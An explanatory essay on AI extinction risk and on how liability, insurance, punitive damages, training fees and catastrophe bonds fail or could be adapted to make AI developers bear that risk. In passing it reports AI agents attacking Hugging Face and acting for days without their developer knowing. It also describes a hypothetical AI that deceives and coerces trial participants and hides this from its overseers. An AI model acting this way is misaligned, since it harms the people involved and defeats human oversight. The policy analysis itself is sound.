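Estimates of extinction risk have no track record, unlike weather forecasts, which can be checked by counting how often it rained on days given a 10% chance of rain. Humanity's survival wouldn't prove a 10% estimate of extinction wrong, since that estimate implies a 90% chance of survival.

Critics say the numbers suggest more precision than the evidence can support. The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, objects to treating a warning about 2030 as established science. Anyone who gives a date is also claiming that dangerous abilities will arrive by then, that someone will deploy them and that they will defeat every safeguard. Davila Montenegro doesn't reject forecasting, but thinks a credible forecast should state its assumptions and what evidence would change it. Most p(doom) figures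 don't meet that standard. Axios reports that inside AI companies, a 10% estimate can simply be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

AI Impacts replies that people can't avoid guessing about the future, because every policy is a bet on it. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of extinction, and would cost 0.1% of the value that extinction would destroy. If p is the probability of extinction without the precaution, the precaution is worth its cost when

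0.5 × p > 0.001, which means p > 0.2%.

A government that accepts these terms and still refuses the precaution is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%, even if no official mentions a number. The tournament's experts (3%) and superforecasters (0.38%) would both take the precaution, so a rough estimate is enough for this decision. If the precaution cost ten times as much, the threshold would be 2%, and only the experts would take it.

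This reasoning also has a weakness, because it requires knowing what the precaution achieves. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) is unsure how large the risk is but supports mathematical research on AI safety. Gowers writes that reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. The multiplication is correct, but no one could tell whether a research program had reduced the risk by 0.1% or not at all. With eight billion lives at stake, even an invented reduction can make almost any project look worthwhile.

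Stating a risk as a number rather than in words lets other people find mistakes in the estimate. An official who calls extinction "a real possibility" might mean 1% or 40%, so nobody can show that the official is wrong. Researchers' odd answers about losing control of AI came to light only because they had given percentages that could not all be right. Forecasters can also predict smaller events that people will live to check. LEAP's experts thought that if AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, there is a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031. Repeated failures on such forecasts would be a reason to stop relying on the same people's estimates of extinction, though successes wouldn't prove those estimates right.

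The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers about their tolerance for AI risk, finishing before the summer's incidents became known. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, IST reports that 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept to keep pursuing American leadership in AI. The survey didn't ask for a percentage, so respondents who gave the same answer could have had very different probabilities in mind.

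## Why would extinction leave no one to bear the cost?

If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue over the loss, pay for it, receive compensation or learn from it. Nearly all the ordinary pressures that make companies careful depend on someone doing one of these things after an accident. A company therefore has much less financial reason to prevent extinction than to prevent a far smaller disaster.

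Economists use the word "externality" for a cost that falls on people other than those who decide on an activity. The law professor Gabriel Weil applies the idea to AI in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. When OpenAI sells a product to a customer, the product may harm somebody who had no part in the sale, so the price doesn't reflect that harm.

### How liability makes companies careful

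Tort law, which lets people sue over most kinds of harm other than a broken contract, puts the cost back on whoever caused it. Suppose a product has a 3% chance of causing an accident that does $100 million of damage, and a safety test would lower the chance to 1%. If the company has to pay for the damage, the test saves it, on average,

(0.03 − 0.01) × $100 million = $2 million.

The company will run the test if it costs less than $2 million. That is also the right decision for everyone else, because the test prevents $2 million of harm on average. In general, a company takes a precaution when it costs less than the damages multiplied by the resulting drop in the probability of harm. No official has to tell the company which test to run. Weil thinks this is the main advantage of liability for AI, since even the leading developers don't yet know how to make their systems safe.

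All this requires a victim who can make a claim. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July, had no contract with OpenAI, but it could still demand a full log of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing power for community defenses. OpenAI had not agreed to these demands, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Liability can be slow and uncertain even when the victim is a solvent company with lawyers.

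### When the harm is bigger than the company

A bankrupt company pays what it has and no more. Write p for the probability of a disaster, H for the harm in dollars and A for the company's assets. Then

expected liability = p × min(H, A),

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. If no court survives to order the payment, the expected liability is zero, whatever the company owns.

Putting extinction into the formula requires a price for a human life. US agencies use roughly $10 million when they weigh the benefits of a safety rule against its costs. For eight billion people,

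H = 8 billion × $10 million = $80 quadrillion.

If p is 1%, the expected harm is $800 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion would face an expected liability of at most 1% of its value, or $10 billion, which is one dollar for every $80,000 of expected harm. It would face that liability only if the courts still worked after the disaster, and it would face none if everyone died.

| Disaster | Harm | Most the company could pay | Expected liability at p = 1% | Share of harm covered |
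|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | $500 million | $500 million | $5 million | 100% |
| 100,000 deaths | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 100% |
| 10 million deaths | $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 1% |
| Nearly everyone dies, but courts survive | about $80 quadrillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion | about 0.001% |
| Extinction | $80 quadrillion | nothing | nothing | 0% |

Liability works well at the top of the table, which includes California's legal threshold for a catastrophe. Beyond 100,000 deaths, further deaths cost the company nothing more. Suppose the company can afford only one of two precautions. One removes a 1% risk of an accident that kills 100,000 people, and the other removes a 1% risk of extinction. The first would reduce the company's expected liability by $10 billion, while the second wouldn't reduce it at all.

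A value of $1 trillion is realistic for a leading AI company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) named Anthropic as one of three American companies that might go public above that value this year. But a company's market value depends mostly on its expected future profits, and much of it would vanish after a catastrophe. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the money Anthropic has on hand at about $131 billion, enough to pay $10 million for each of about 13,000 deaths. Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so in a bankruptcy the victims might have to compete with its suppliers for payment.

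The $10 million figure is open to dispute. Weil says that courts tend to award less, largely because they don't count what a life was worth to the person who lost it. But even at $1 million a life, extinction would do 8,000 times more harm than a $1 trillion company could pay for, so the choice of figure hardly matters here. The $800 trillion figure for removing a 1% risk shows how far the company's incentive falls short, but it isn't a sensible safety budget, since it is several times what the world produces in a year.

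### The judgment-proof problem

Someone who can't pay the damages a court could award is "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects people's behavior. A person with $30,000 treats an accident with $100,000 of liability the same as one with $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

Shavell found that the person may take too little care, and may also do things that a fully liable person would not do at all. His example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. If it had to pay for the whole loss, it might not build the plant.

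Suppose an accident at the plant would cost $5 billion and a safety system would cut the probability of an accident from 2% to 1%. The system would prevent $50 million of harm on average (1% of $5 billion), but would save the electricity company only $1 million (1% of the $100 million it could lose). If the system costs $10 million, the company would refuse to buy it even though the public would want it.

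The problem is smaller under some legal rules than others. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the electricity company has $600 million instead of $100 million, and a court would consider it negligent to run the plant without the safety system.

- Under strict liability, the system saves 1% of $600 million, or $6 million. The company still won't spend $10 million on it.
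- Under negligence, the system removes the company's liability altogether, which saves 2% of $600 million, or $12 million. The company buys it.

A negligence rule can lead a company to take proper care even if it couldn't pay for the whole accident. But a court has to know what proper care is, which is hard when the technology's makers disagree about it. The rule also doesn't help with extinction, because the company would expect no court to be left to find it negligent.

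According to Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. He proposes punitive damages for near misses, so that companies pay for the risk before a disaster happens. Another possible remedy is to require anyone who takes up a dangerous activity to have a minimum level of assets or insurance. Shavell (2005) analyzed such requirements in general terms in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

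Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concluded with some surprise that other pressures on AI companies, including the race for market share, matter at least as much as this problem. Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive an unexpected bill for $20 billion, while several startups probably could not. But Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Shavell's model assumes that people care only about the money they have now, not about future profits, status or ambition.

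This argument is persuasive for a $20 billion accident, and more so now than in 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. But at $10 million per death, $20 billion corresponds to only 2,000 deaths. Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that insurers could cover, so we can infer little from the argument about harms thousands of times larger.

### Why insurance fails too

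An insurer can pay for a loss that would ruin one customer because most of its other customers have no loss that year. Suppose 10,000 factories each have a 1% chance a year of a fire that does $1 million of damage. The insurer can expect about 100 fires, and the number will almost always fall between 70 and 130. If it charges each factory a little over $10,000 and keeps a reserve, it can pay the claims nearly every year.

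The calculation works only if a fire at one factory doesn't cause fires at the others. If 10,000 companies use the same AI model, and a hidden flaw has a 1% chance of costing every one of them $1 million in the same year, the average loss is still $100 million a year, but the actual bill is either nothing or $10 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses", as CSIS reports. Extinction is the extreme case because it would strike every customer and the insurer at once.

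Insurers also have limited capital. Trout estimates that no single company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, even by combining several policies. All US property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion beyond what they expect to owe. If they spent all of it on one disaster, they could pay about $10 million for each of 110,000 deaths.

AI developers have far less cover than the maximum. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, according to CSIS. That would pay for 30 deaths at $10 million each, fewer than California's threshold for a catastrophe. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Both companies have reportedly looked into "captives", insurance companies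 that they would own. A captive can organize a company's savings, but it adds no new money unless it buys cover from outside insurers.

Insurers also lack past data on AI. They know roughly what a warehouse fire costs because they have paid for thousands of them, but the losses CSIS lists from AI-generated falsehoods and other AI disputes range from 812 Canadian dollars, over a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion. A premium based on such a range is largely a guess. In 2025, the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, tested generative AI (AI that produces content such as text and images) against the industry's nine usual conditions for an insurable risk. Generative AI failed three outright, including the limit on the largest possible loss and the requirement that the insurer know enough about what the customer is doing.

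No insurer will ever have past data on human extinction, so it would have to rely on forecasts, and the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of about eight. Even a policy with a perfectly calculated premium could never pay out, because no one would be left to file a claim or receive the money.

Judgment-proof companies have another reason not to buy insurance. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would go toward damages he would not have had to pay anyway. And insurance improves safety only when the insurer can see how careful customers are and charge careless ones more. Otherwise, being insured gives customers less reason to be careful. AI developers are hard to observe from outside, and in the summer of 2026 even OpenAI did not know for days what its own agents were doing.

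In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warns investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company adds that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

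Companies list many unlikely events in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about the limits of insurance, because brokers and researchers had already found the same thing. If anything, the warning's "may" is too cautious, since the industry certainly lacks the capacity to cover a disaster that killed ten million people.

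### What insurers now exclude

Most business insurance policies predate generative AI and don't mention it, so insurers have been covering many AI losses without having priced them. They are now starting to exclude AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three optional exclusions introduced by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers.

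| ISO form | Type of cover | What it excludes if generative AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" covers wrongs such as defamation. CG 40 47 applies to any harm "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects courts to argue about that phrase. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a broader exclusion, for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, an insurer might refuse to pay just because someone suing its customer had mentioned AI.

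According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. AIG obtained permission but said it had no plans to apply the exclusion. But by September, the ISO wording was on thousands of policies, according to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. ISO is also drafting exclusions for AI agents. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

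Some insurers are instead selling separate AI policies. Cowbell, for example, has announced cover for small US businesses that use AI agents (Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026)). Cyber insurance developed the same way, after insurers removed hacking from ordinary policies. But specialist AI policies are limited to $25 million to $50 million per customer, enough to cover at most five deaths at $10 million each.

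These exclusions mostly apply to businesses that use AI, and to ordinary harms such as a defamatory chatbot or a faulty product. Insurers did not write them with extinction in mind, but the exclusions show that insurers are nervous about AI harms millions of times smaller. An exclusion can make a company more careful, because the company then pays for its own accidents, as long as it has the money. But insurers then have no reason to inspect it.

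When private insurers would not cover nuclear accidents and terrorism, the US government agreed to pay part of the largest losses. It could do so because it can borrow money and future taxpayers can repay the debt over decades, but after extinction there would be no taxpayers to repay it.

### Learning, share prices and reputation

Courts and insurers make companies careful, but companies also learn from their mistakes. Airlines, for example, learn from crash investigations, whereas after human extinction no one would be left to learn from what went wrong and try again.

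Suppose developers make 20 attempts to build a superintelligence, each with a 5% chance of failing. If people can survive a failure, they can expect about one and can make the remaining attempts safer. If a single failure would kill everyone, the chance of surviving all 20 attempts is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Survivors would probably conclude from their perfect safety record that the method had been safe all along, but their record would contain no extinctions whether the risk was large or small.

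Smaller accidents can serve as warnings if they come first, and Weil's proposal depends on such warnings. In an article for LawAI, he writes that liability deals poorly with uninsurable risks if these warning shots are unlikely.

Share prices might seem to be a better safeguard, because investors look ahead. If they expect a company to cause an oil spill, they sell its shares, and its managers notice. But extinction makes every investment worthless, not only shares in the company that caused it. Suppose an investor can put $100 into an AI company's shares, which will be worth $200 if humanity survives, or into government bonds, which will be worth $110. With a probability p of extinction, the expected values are

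shares: (1 − p) × $200
bonds: (1 − p) × $110.

The shares are worth about 1.8 times as much as the bonds whatever p is, so an investor who raises their estimate of p from 1% to 20% has no new financial reason to sell. Someone who bets against the company and turns out to be right can't collect the winnings. People who fear extinction might save less and spend more now, but that would lower the price of long-term investments in general, not the dangerous company's shares in particular.

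A company that spent heavily on preventing extinction might see its share price fall, because its shareholders would pay for the work while everyone, including its competitors' shareholders, would benefit. Share prices may still give some indirect protection. Investors do lose money if a company causes a smaller disaster or provokes a government into shutting it down, and some precautions against those events would also reduce the risk of extinction.

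Concern for reputation pushes companies to fix faults that customers can see and would leave over. AI companies work hard to stop their models from inventing facts because customers notice and complain. Customers can't see a small chance of catastrophe, so a company that reduces it gains little business. Trout adds that a disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island would damage the whole AI industry's reputation. A careless company therefore benefits from the reputation of careful ones and bears only part of the reputational damage from its own carelessness. Extinction would leave no customers to lose, so the company wouldn't bear even that part.

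### The last one percent

The $80 quadrillion figure counts only people alive today. By that measure, a war that killed 99% of humanity would do $79.2 quadrillion of harm, and killing the remaining 80 million people would add only $0.8 quadrillion. Parfit thought killing those last survivors would be by far the greater loss because it would also prevent later generations from existing, and the figure leaves those generations out. If Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives is right, extinction would prevent about 1.25 million times as many lives as there are people now.

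The last step also matters legally. Eighty million survivors, more than the population of France, probably couldn't collect much money, but they could set up courts, find out what had happened and forbid anyone to do it again.

The main objection to Parfit's argument is that people who are never born aren't deprived of anything. Unlike a murder victim, who loses the rest of a life, they never exist and so can't be worse off. On this view, the deaths of the last 80 million people are terrible for those 80 million, but less bad than the deaths of the 7.92 billion before them.

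The strict form of this view has a consequence that few people accept. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly and the waste poisons people 300 years later. The policy would also have changed where people lived and whom they met, so those victims would never have been born under a safer policy. If their lives are still worth living, the strict view implies that the government has harmed none of them. Parfit himself raised this problem. It shows that the interests of future people must count for something even when our choices determine who they are, but it doesn't show that we have a duty to bring them into existence. A person could reasonably condemn the careless burial and still doubt that 10^16 lives never lived are a loss.

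The argument about liability holds whether or not future generations count. The company in the table covers none of the harm of extinction to people alive today, and counting future generations makes the harm it ignores larger.

### Developers would die too

People would still have one incentive not to cause human extinction, because it would kill them, their families and everyone else they love. Weil accepts that this is bad for them, but says they feel it less than they would feel the loss of eight billion people and all future civilization.

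By the measure used above, a single developer's life is one eight-billionth of the harm. If a company has 5,000 employees, together they make up about one part in 1.6 million of humanity. Including ten friends and relatives for each raises the share to about one part in 145,000. A founder who valued their own life at $1 billion, a hundred times the official figure, would count a 1% chance of extinction as a personal cost of $10 million. The expected harm to everyone, with each life valued at the official figure, is 80 million times greater.

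The comparison understates the incentive to avoid extinction in one respect. Most people fear death in a way that a dollar figure doesn't capture, and many care about strangers. Few would knowingly press a button with a 50% chance of killing everyone for any amount of money. Fear of death therefore does protect against large, obvious risks.

Fear of one's own death is a much less reliable deterrent against small risks than against large ones. A healthy 45-year-old already has a few percent chance of dying within ten years, so an extra 1% might not change how that person lives. Advanced AI might also cure diseases, and someone who cared only about living longer could decide that the gamble was worth taking, especially late in life. Weil wants developers to be as cautious as if they "owned the world" and would lose all its value by destroying it, but a person thinking only about their own life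 will accept risks that such an owner would refuse.

A developer's fear of extinction also depends on how likely they think it is. One who puts the chance at one in a million has almost no selfish reason to slow down, even if the true chance is 10%. A court, by contrast, can make a company pay for harm from a danger that its managers had dismissed.

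## Can developers be made to pay for the risk beforehand?

Governments and courts could make AI developers pay for the risk of extinction before it happens, and legal scholars have proposed several ways to do it. Most of these would make companies more careful about accidents that people survive. But if no smaller accident comes first, only a fee due before training would make a company pay for the risk of extinction. A government could also refuse to permit the training, which doesn't rely on payment. Both approaches require an estimate of the risk in advance, which nobody can yet make reliably.

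### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of disaster through lawsuits over accidents small enough to reach court. If an AI system does modest harm in a way that suggests it could have done far worse, the company would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the harm they suffered. The extra money would reflect the risk the company took of causing a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

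Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A court finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants, giving each $20 million on top of the $100,000.

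Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA).

- S is the punitive damages for one plaintiff.
- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate.
- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct.
- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the uninsurable risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all compensable harms.

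If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by 10%, EP is 0.2. Suppose a model causes two kinds of accident that do equal amounts of harm. It gives wrong medical answers, with an EP of 0.2, and it deceives its overseers, with an EP of 1. The average EP is 0.6. People harmed by wrong answers would share one-sixth of N (0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.6), and people harmed by deception would share five-sixths. Most of the punitive damages would therefore go to victims of the kind of accident whose prevention does more to reduce the uninsurable risk.

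### How large the damages would have to be

Suppose a company releases a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. If extinction would do $80 quadrillion of harm, the expected cost is

0.000001 × $80 quadrillion = $80 billion.

Suppose the model also has a 10% chance of first causing a smaller accident that victims can sue over. The company would pay only in that case, so a court that wanted it to expect an $80 billion bill would have to award

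$80 billion ÷ 0.1 = $800 billion.

The formula gives this result if CT is the harm expected beforehand. If the smaller accident would do $100 million of harm, CT is 10% of that, or $10 million. The victims' compensation is ten times CT, so together they receive ten times N. But Weil also writes that estimating CT means working out how much harm the system actually did. CT would then be $100 million, the victims would receive $80 billion in total, and the company would expect to pay only $8 billion. The clinical trial example has the same shortfall, because it doesn't divide by the chance of the accident. The $800 billion award better fits Weil's stated goal, which is for companies to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

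An award of $800 billion is about six times the money Anthropic has on hand, and it would take most of the value of a $1 trillion company. So the judgment-proof problem returns. If q is the chance of a smaller accident, A is the company's assets and H is the harm of extinction, the largest extinction risk that a court could fully charge for is

q × A ÷ H = 0.1 × $1 trillion ÷ $80 quadrillion = 1.25 in a million.

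Above that level, extra risk doesn't increase what a company would have to pay. It would face the same $1 trillion loss in court whether its model had a 0.01% or a 1% chance of killing everyone. This is a serious limit, because the median researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from all future AI. Even if a thousand releases shared that risk equally, each would carry 50 chances in a million, 40 times the risk a court could charge for.

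The threat would still matter, because a 10% chance of losing the whole company is a good reason to wait. In the AXRP interview, Weil says a developer who sees a one-in-a-million chance of extinction should be willing to delay for six months until better safety tools exist.

### Preventing small accidents without reducing the large risk

A company could lower its expected payment by preventing the smaller accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of extinction. For example, it might train a model not to deceive people in everyday work, but the model might still deceive them when it had more to gain. If this training cut the chance of a smaller accident from 10% to 1% and left the extinction risk at one in a million, the court would have to award $8 trillion after an accident to keep the company's expected payment at $80 billion. If the company could pay at most $1 trillion,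 its expected payment would fall to $10 billion.

In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this could happen and relies on the elasticity terms, EP and EA, to prevent it. If a company can fix one type of accident without reducing the larger danger, that type has a low EP and carries little of the punitive damages. This works when victims can sue over several types of accident. If only one type is left, EP equals EA, so the terms cancel and don't affect the award. A company that prevented every accident people could sue over would pay nothing.

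The proposal doesn't need many near misses. Weil points out that companies only have to expect them, and ideally would be so careful that no court ever made an award. The July attack on Hugging Face suggests that such warnings do happen. It also shows how hard a court's job would be, because the court would have to estimate the chance that the same agents could have caused an uninsurable disaster. METR's investigation did not cover that question.

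Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the threat of punitive damages would make companies safer. Courts' estimates would vary so much that a company might consider good lawyers a better investment than safety research. Existing law is also an obstacle, because courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the US Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary compensation. In the clinical trial, they would be 200 times ordinary compensation.

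Weil doesn't expect courts to make this change. The scholars Polinsky and Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for a wrongdoer's chance of escaping liability, but courts have not adopted their rule. A legislature could change the malice requirement by statute, which might also answer the constitutional objection that companies had no warning.

### Strict liability

Victims have to win a case before a court can add anything to their compensation. Under a negligence rule, they would have to name a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, which is hard when nobody knows how to make an advanced AI system safe. Weil therefore wants courts to apply strict liability to training and releasing dangerous models. Courts already do this for activities classed as abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and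 keeping a pet tiger.

Strict liability also covers decisions that courts usually don't examine in a negligence case. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court might ask whether an AI company ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have built the model. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not it was careful, so it has a reason to consider both questions and to look for safety methods that aren't yet standard.

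van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, identify another weakness of negligence. A company may avoid investigating a danger because its own records could later help a plaintiff. Strict liability reduces that temptation, since the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. But they also note that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could raise the cost of insurance enough to hurt the people it is supposed to protect.

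Strict liability alone does nothing about extinction, because someone still has to sue afterwards. It can even work less well than negligence when a company can't pay for the whole accident, as with Shavell's power plant. Weil adds punitive damages to address this.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the company could release it only with enough cover. An insurer would then also assess the risk, and it would lose money if it were too optimistic. Without that check, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, the companies most eager to release a model may be those that underestimate its danger. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance probably won't work without liability, because an insurer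 has little reason to care how safe a company is if nobody can win a claim against that company.

Private insurers can't cover the largest accidents, so some proposals would have the government pay for damage above a certain level. The usual precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to encourage investment in nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* lists the current amounts under the Act.

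| Source of money | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory policy | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, after an accident | About $15 billion, or up to $158 million per reactor |
| Surcharge | The same owners, if claims may exceed both amounts above | About $750 million, or $7.9 million per reactor |
| Further relief | Congress decides whether to provide any | No fixed amount |

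The first three amounts total a little over $16 billion. eCFR's *Title 10* caps the owner's payments to the industry pool at about $24.7 million a year for each reactor per accident, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years. A plant that lets its cover lapse can lose its license.

The largest US test came at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. This is good evidence that the system can compensate people after a moderate accident, but little evidence of how it would perform after one costing $16 billion.

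In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar arrangement for AI. Developers could form a mutual, an insurance company they own together, which would set safety standards for its members. The government would cover losses above the mutual's limit. They argue that the government would have to help after a disaster anyway, so it should agree to do so beforehand and demand something in return, such as better security or payments from the companies.

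Others object to letting companies keep their profits while the public covers their losses, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes. Weil thinks Price-Anderson is a bad model for AI because engineers know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. The liability limit could also make companies less careful than they are now. With a $16 billion limit, a $1 trillion AI company that caused $500 billion of damage would avoid paying $484 billion that it could afford. A much higher limit would reduce this problem, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) says there may be little political support for any backstop until after an AI disaster.

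A larger fund would not solve the problem for extinction, because insurers set premiums according to the claims they expect to pay, and they would pay none after extinction. A company that removed a 1% risk of extinction might therefore get no discount, unless the same precaution also prevented smaller accidents. A state backstop has the same weakness because, as Trout observes, governments could not be made to pay for an existential catastrophe either.

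### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one company causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, its competitors should cover the rest. The proposal is modeled on the state guaranty associations through which US insurers cover the claims of a failed insurer.

Suppose there are five companies worth $1 trillion each, and one causes a $3 trillion disaster. It pays $1 trillion, and the other four pay $500 billion each. If the other four had expected a 1% chance of this, each would have faced an expected cost of $5 billion, which would be a reason to inspect that rival, press it to slow down, or give it better safety tools. Friedman thinks companies could do this faster and with more knowledge than a regulator. They might need an exemption from antitrust law to cooperate.

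Sharing the cost could also tempt a company to take more risks, since its rivals would pay part of it. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should pay only once the responsible company has nothing left. But bankrupting a company could do harm if it was close to an important safety discovery, or if a less careful competitor bought its technology. In that case, a government might make rivals pay before the company reaches that point, and make the company repay them over time.

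Friedman would charge riskier companies a larger share of the bill, estimating risk partly from their computing power, model size and revenue. These are easy to measure, but they measure a company's size better than its caution. The scheme also depends on courts holding the first company liable, because otherwise its rivals would have nothing to fear.

All five companies together could pay $5 trillion, which is $10 million for each of 500,000 deaths. In practice they would have less, because a catastrophe would probably make investors sell shares in every AI company. The arrangement could make companies more careful about disasters several times larger than any one of them could pay for. The rivals would not survive extinction either, so they have no financial reason to prevent it.

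### Fees on risky training

Trout proposes that developers of models above a certain size pay the government a fee for each training run, based on the risk. In return, the government would cover some of their liability. Because developers would pay beforehand, they couldn't avoid paying by later going bankrupt or killing everyone. Trout notes that the fee is in effect what economists call a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm that an activity does to others.

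For a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, the fee at full price would be $80 billion. If the company cut the risk to one in ten million, it would save $72 billion, whether or not an accident happened. The fee for a run with a one-in-10,000 chance would be $8 trillion, which no company could pay, so it would amount to a ban.

Someone still has to estimate the probability. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and reward them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. If the experts predict that 10% will say "one in a million" and 20% do, that answer is surprisingly common, and those who gave it earn more. Under certain assumptions, experts do best by answering honestly. The government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, so the developer would have no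 incentive to understate its own risk.

Honest experts can still be wrong. If two groups disagreed as much as AI experts and superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament, one group's estimates could lead to an $80 billion fee and the other's to a fee of about $10 billion. The larger fee might stop the training, while a large company might be willing to pay the smaller one.

Weil has a different objection. A tax suits carbon dioxide because every ton does about the same damage, but two AI models of the same size can carry very different risks, so the government needs to tax misalignment rather than AI in general. The government charged nuclear plants a fixed amount per unit of power output for its indemnity. Trout points out that this gave operators no reason to be careful once they had chosen a plant's size. A fee based only on computing power would have the same fault.

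Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list some practical advantages of a tax. Governments already know how to collect taxes and audit companies, and Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority when other laws might need a larger one. The revenue could also fund oversight. But they count catastrophic risk among the harms that are hard to quantify beforehand, and they warn that companies may treat a tax as a fee rather than a reason to change what they do.

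### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds also require money before the disaster, but it comes from investors. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes a version in which investors put money into a separate fund and the developer pays them a high rate of interest. If an AI disaster of a kind specified in advance happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose their money. The interest rate would depend partly on an independent index of each company's safety, so a careless developer would pay more.

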